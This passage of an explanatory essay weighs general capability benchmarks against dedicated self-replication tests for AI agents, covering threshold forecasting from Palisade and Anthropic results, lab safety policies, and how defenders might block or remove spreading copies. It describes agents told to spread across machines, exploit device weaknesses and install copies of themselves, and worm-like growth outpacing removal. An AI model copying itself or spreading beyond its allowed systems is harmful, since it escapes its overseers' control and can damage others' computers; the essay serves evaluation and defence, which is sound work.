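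Isolation costs more in staff time than in equipment. Evaluators have to build a network the agent can't reach beyond and watch the runs. Anthropic put a firewall around its eight cloud machines, and Guan and colleagues built a separate network for their worm. General benchmarks need isolation too, but an agent that escapes while following instructions to spread could do more damage than one that escapes while repairing software. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several prominent hacking incidents in 2026 involving AI agents, so evaluators can't treat this risk as hypothetical.

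A larger budget can't remove the legal limits on replication tests. In most countries, breaking into a computer without its owner's permission is a crime, and an agent that opened accounts under a false identity could violate a company's terms of service or fraud law. Evaluators can ask a hosting company for permission or build an imitation of its service, but an imitation will lack some of the real obstacles. METR's tasks leave out obstacles such as identity checks, payments and fraud teams. A dedicated test could therefore add the most information about these parts of replication, but they are also the hardest to test lawfully.

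Both kinds of test also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which requires a model to reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Models went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. Scores on Palisade's test rose from 6% to 81% in less than a year. A replication test is probably easier to rebuild than a task-horizon benchmark, because evaluators can add a defence to the target without timing how long people take, though they have to run some older models again to keep the scores comparable.

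Many people can share the cost of a general benchmark. If testers used a $2 million general suite to answer four questions about each of 25 models, such as whether the model could speed up AI research, each answer would cost $20,000. A $300,000 replication test that answered one question about each of ten models would cost $30,000 per answer, even though it was much cheaper to build.

This comparison matters more to someone deciding which kind of test to fund than to an evaluator who already has the general scores, because the money for those scores is already spent. For that evaluator, the best way to reduce the cost of a replication test is to make its results useful for models that are never run on it.

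### Using one replication test for many models

Evaluators can do this by finding the general score at which models begin to pass the replication test, and then watching for new models that approach that score. The method has four steps:

1. Run the replication test on models with a wide range of general scores, from ones that always fail to ones that usually pass.
2. Plot the success rate against the general score and find where it crosses a chosen level, such as 50%. This is the threshold.
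3. Measure the general scores of new models and estimate when they will reach the threshold.
4. Run the replication test again on the first models that come close.

If the general score is a time horizon, the third step uses a simple formula:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

Palisade's results give a rough example. A logistic curve through the points for Claude Opus 4.5 (4.9 hours, 16%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours, 81%) reaches 50% at a horizon of about 8 hours. A developer whose best model had a one-hour horizon would be three doublings short of that, which would take a year if horizons doubled every four months, or 21 months if they doubled every seven.

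Results from the other models show how far to trust the curve. It predicts a 25% success rate for GPT-5.4, which has a horizon of 5.7 hours, and the actual rate of 33% is well within sampling error. It does worse on weaker models, predicting 0.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 6% for GPT-5, when the actual rates were 6% and 0%. METR's horizon estimates also have wide intervals, so the true threshold could easily be half or twice as high. The threshold applies only to Palisade's undefended target, and a system would presumably need a longer horizon to replicate against real opposition.

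The method works best if the general-competence view is right. Otherwise, a single threshold could give false reassurance about a model that is unusually good at replication. An evaluator worried about this could start testing at the lowest horizon at which any model has passed, which in Palisade's data is Claude Opus 4's 1 hour 41 minutes. This is safer than waiting until a model's horizon reaches 8 hours, but every model in between would need its own test, so the method would avoid much less testing.

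### Anthropic's forecast for small models

Anthropic's experiments on household devices led to a public forecast of this kind. GLM-5.2 had completed the replication sequence and small models had not, so Zhou and Freeman used GLM-5.2's general capability level as the threshold. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the researchers tracked how quickly small, freely available models had improved and estimated that one could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

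The date depends on small models continuing to improve at their historical rate. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Zhou and Freeman themselves call the date a rough estimate.

Outsiders can check the forecast with any general measure that covers small and large models, though a different measure from Anthropic's might give a different date. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The next-highest open-weight models, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 44. A small model that scored 51 on the same version of the index would be an obvious candidate for a replication test.

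The experiment shows that GLM-5.2's score of 51 is enough, but a small model might not need to score that high. The threshold could be anywhere between 51 and the score of the strongest model that failed. If that model scored 44 and small models gained one point a month, this alone would make the date a small model reaches the threshold uncertain by seven months, which is longer than the whole forecast period. Testing a few models with scores in between would narrow the range more than a better estimate of the trend would.

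So far, no published test appears to show a small model completing Anthropic's sequence, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Even if a small model matches GLM-5.2's general score by the forecast date, it may not be able to replicate on household devices, because GLM-5.2 itself never had to work at the speed of cheap hardware. Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5.2 produces about 43,000 output tokens per task in its index. At the 0.39 tokens per second that Anthropic got from 15 television boxes, a model that needed as many tokens would take about 31 hours per task.

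*Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a related but stronger prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of such replicators could be ready in 6 to 12 months and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For that to happen, small models would have to reach GLM-5.2's level, get past real security, and spread faster than people could remove them. Anthropic's test didn't measure the last two.

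Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". As Nolan reports, he pointed out that Anthropic's own software launched the agents, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He is right that this isn't a demonstration of a rogue AI system, but an easy test can still provide an early warning. A model that can't spread across machines with no login almost certainly can't spread across machines that require one, so the level of general capability needed to pass the easy test is a lower bound on the level needed in the real world. Evaluators can use the test to decide when to begin more realistic ones, but not to predict when replication will actually happen. Zhou and Freeman invite such a prediction by suggesting at the start of their post that small models may be "months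 away" from being capable enough.

### When to measure the threshold again

The threshold depends on the harness, the targets and how developers trained the models, so evaluators can't measure it once and rely on it indefinitely.

A better harness can lower the threshold without changing the models. In one of Anthropic's experiments, small models left notes for later copies of themselves about which approaches had worked. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that Qwen3.5-9B's success rate at setting up a model on a device rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones. The model's score on general benchmarks would not show this gain, because its weights stayed the same and those benchmarks don't include notes from earlier attempts.

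New defences can raise the threshold. For example, Britain has banned default passwords on connected devices, which removes one of the easiest ways to break into them. If a test still uses targets with weaknesses that manufacturers have mostly fixed, its threshold will be too low for today's devices.

Specialised training is the most direct way for the two scores to diverge. Someone with a model's weights could train it on replication tasks, which might raise its replication score a lot but its general score very little. The same could happen by accident if a developer trained a model heavily on managing servers. An evaluator who sees an unusual jump in a related skill therefore has a reason to run the replication test, even if the model's general score is below the threshold.

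Evaluators can check for most of these changes cheaply by retesting one or two reference models near the threshold. If a reference model succeeds in 10 of 50 runs with last year's harness and 25 of 50 with a new one, the threshold has fallen, and models that were just below the old one need a new test. If the success rate hardly changes, evaluators can keep using the old threshold for a while.

A change in the speed of AI progress is a different problem, because it changes when a model reaches a threshold but not the threshold itself. The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that progress in Anthropic's benchmark scores recently sped up by 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If an evaluator had used the old rate to forecast that Anthropic would reach some threshold in 12 months, the new rate would shorten that to about 6 months, with a range of 4 to 8 based on METR's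 interval. Progress in small open-weight models may not have sped up as much. But evaluators can correct for a faster trend by updating the general scores, without running another replication test.

### What the developers chose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that specifies which abilities would make the company add safeguards. All three once gave replication a formal place in these policies, then removed it or reduced its role between October 2024 and April 2025.

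Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, treated early signs of self-replication as a reason to apply a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic then tests the model further and prepares stronger safeguards, but reaching the checkpoint doesn't automatically trigger ASL-3.

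This resembles the method described above, in which a company uses a general score to decide when to look more closely. The range also turned out to be sensible. Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4.9 hours, was the first Claude model to pass Palisade's test more than occasionally, and the 50% threshold calculated from Palisade's data is near the top of the range. Anthropic couldn't have based the range on these results, which Palisade published a year and a half later. The checkpoint is useful only if the company runs replication tests after reaching it.

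Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* claims that Anthropic dropped self-replication from its ASL-3 thresholds "entirely" in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. This can't be right as stated, because Anthropic had already replaced that threshold in 2024. The article quotes none of the policy's text, and some of its figures are unreliable. For example, it estimates that leading models were replicating about 40% of the time by late 2025, while Palisade measured 16% for Claude Opus 4.5. Zhou and Freeman's work also shows that Anthropic still studies replication.

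The article also reports that the February policy replaced Anthropic's binding commitment to halt development if safeguards fell behind with a more flexible "Frontier Safety Roadmap". This change may matter more for replication tests than the wording of any threshold. If a policy obliges a company to do less after a bad result, the result is less likely to change a decision, and the test is worth less.

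OpenAI originally tracked replication under model autonomy. Its revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 made "autonomous replication and adaptation" a research category instead. Research categories cover abilities that could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. The criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, with harm that is either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI studies the research categories but sets no thresholds for them. It does set thresholds for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which overlap with replication. A model that could break into well-defended networks and run machine-learning projects by itself would probably cross one of those thresholds first, but a model that was good at renting servers and avoiding attention might not.

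Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. Google DeepMind removed this threshold in the February 2025 version and did not restore it in the September 2025 version. Both later versions have thresholds for AI research and for the kind of reasoning a model would need to undermine human control.

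These choices are only weak evidence that replication tests add little. The companies made them when the best models were far from being able to replicate, so a general score was enough. That reason had become much weaker by May 2026, when Palisade reported a success rate of 81%. Companies also have a commercial interest in having fewer thresholds that could delay a release. Live in the Future argues that this interest explains the changes, and that companies removed safeguards just as models became better at replicating. The timing doesn't fit well, because most of the changes came before Palisade's scores rose. The article also argues that the same improvements make a model commercially valuable and let it replicate. If so, the general-competence view is right, and the companies lost less information by dropping the replication thresholds than the article implies.

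### Which test to use

An open-weight release needs more caution than a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw the weights afterwards. Other people can build better harnesses for the model, remove its refusals and train it for replication. A general score measures what the model can do today, but the release decision depends on what it could do after a year of such improvements. Evaluators can't safely use model size in place of a test either. In Palisade Research's experiments, a model with 27 billion parameters replicated at least as often as one with 122 billion, although the smaller model's weights were easier to install. Before release, the developer should therefore run a replication test with the best harness available and with a version of the model trained for the task. An end-to-end test is also most realistic for open-weight models, because they can copy their own weights.

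When a general benchmark is saturated, evaluators can sometimes replace it with a combination of others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, so that evaluators can compare models that never took the same tests. This helps only if some of those benchmarks are still hard for the newest models. If none are, a harder replication test may be the quickest way to learn more. An easy one like Palisade's would be of little use, because the newest models are close to its maximum score too.

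A defender needs to know the success rate at each step, which a general score can't provide. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter an agent that found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and then installed a copy 88% of the time. The success rate for a full attack is the product of these, about 37%. Halving any one of the three rates halves the total, so the defender should look for the step where a given amount of money reduces the success rate by the largest proportion, even if that isn't the step where the agent fails most often. The researchers gave the agent ready-made tools for installing the copy, so the 88% should be treated with care. Without those tools, installation might be the step where most attacks already fail.

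Defenders can also try to remove copies after they appear. *Anthropic предупреждает* gives the example of Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices. By isolating infected networks, internet providers could clean up 92% of it in 14 days. If providers removed copies of an AI worm at the same steady rate, they would outpace any worm that took longer than about four days to double. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, so a small difference in the worm's speed could decide whether it grows or dies out. They also expect it could adapt to defences, which Mirai could not do by itself. To find out whether a worm would outpace removal, evaluators would need a test that measures how fast copies spread while somebody is removing them.

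| Situation | Better test | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model far below the threshold | General score | Even the top of its confidence interval, with an allowance for better harnesses, is too low. A replication test would almost certainly end in failure and change nothing. |
| Model near the threshold | End-to-end replication test, with component tests to explain failures | The general score leaves real doubt, and the result could change how the developer secures the model. |
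| Model far above the threshold | General score for weak targets, then a harder replication test with active defenders | Evaluators should assume that it can replicate onto weak targets. They still don't know whether it could survive opposition. |
| Open-weight release | Replication test before release, using the best harness and specialised training | The developer can't undo the release, and other people will improve the model's performance. |
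| Saturated general benchmark | A combined general scale if some benchmarks are still hard, otherwise a harder replication test | Evaluators can make a replication test harder without timing people on tasks that take weeks. |
| Defender choosing which step to block | Component tests, repeated with each defence switched on and off | An overall score can't show which defence reduces the success rate most for its cost. |
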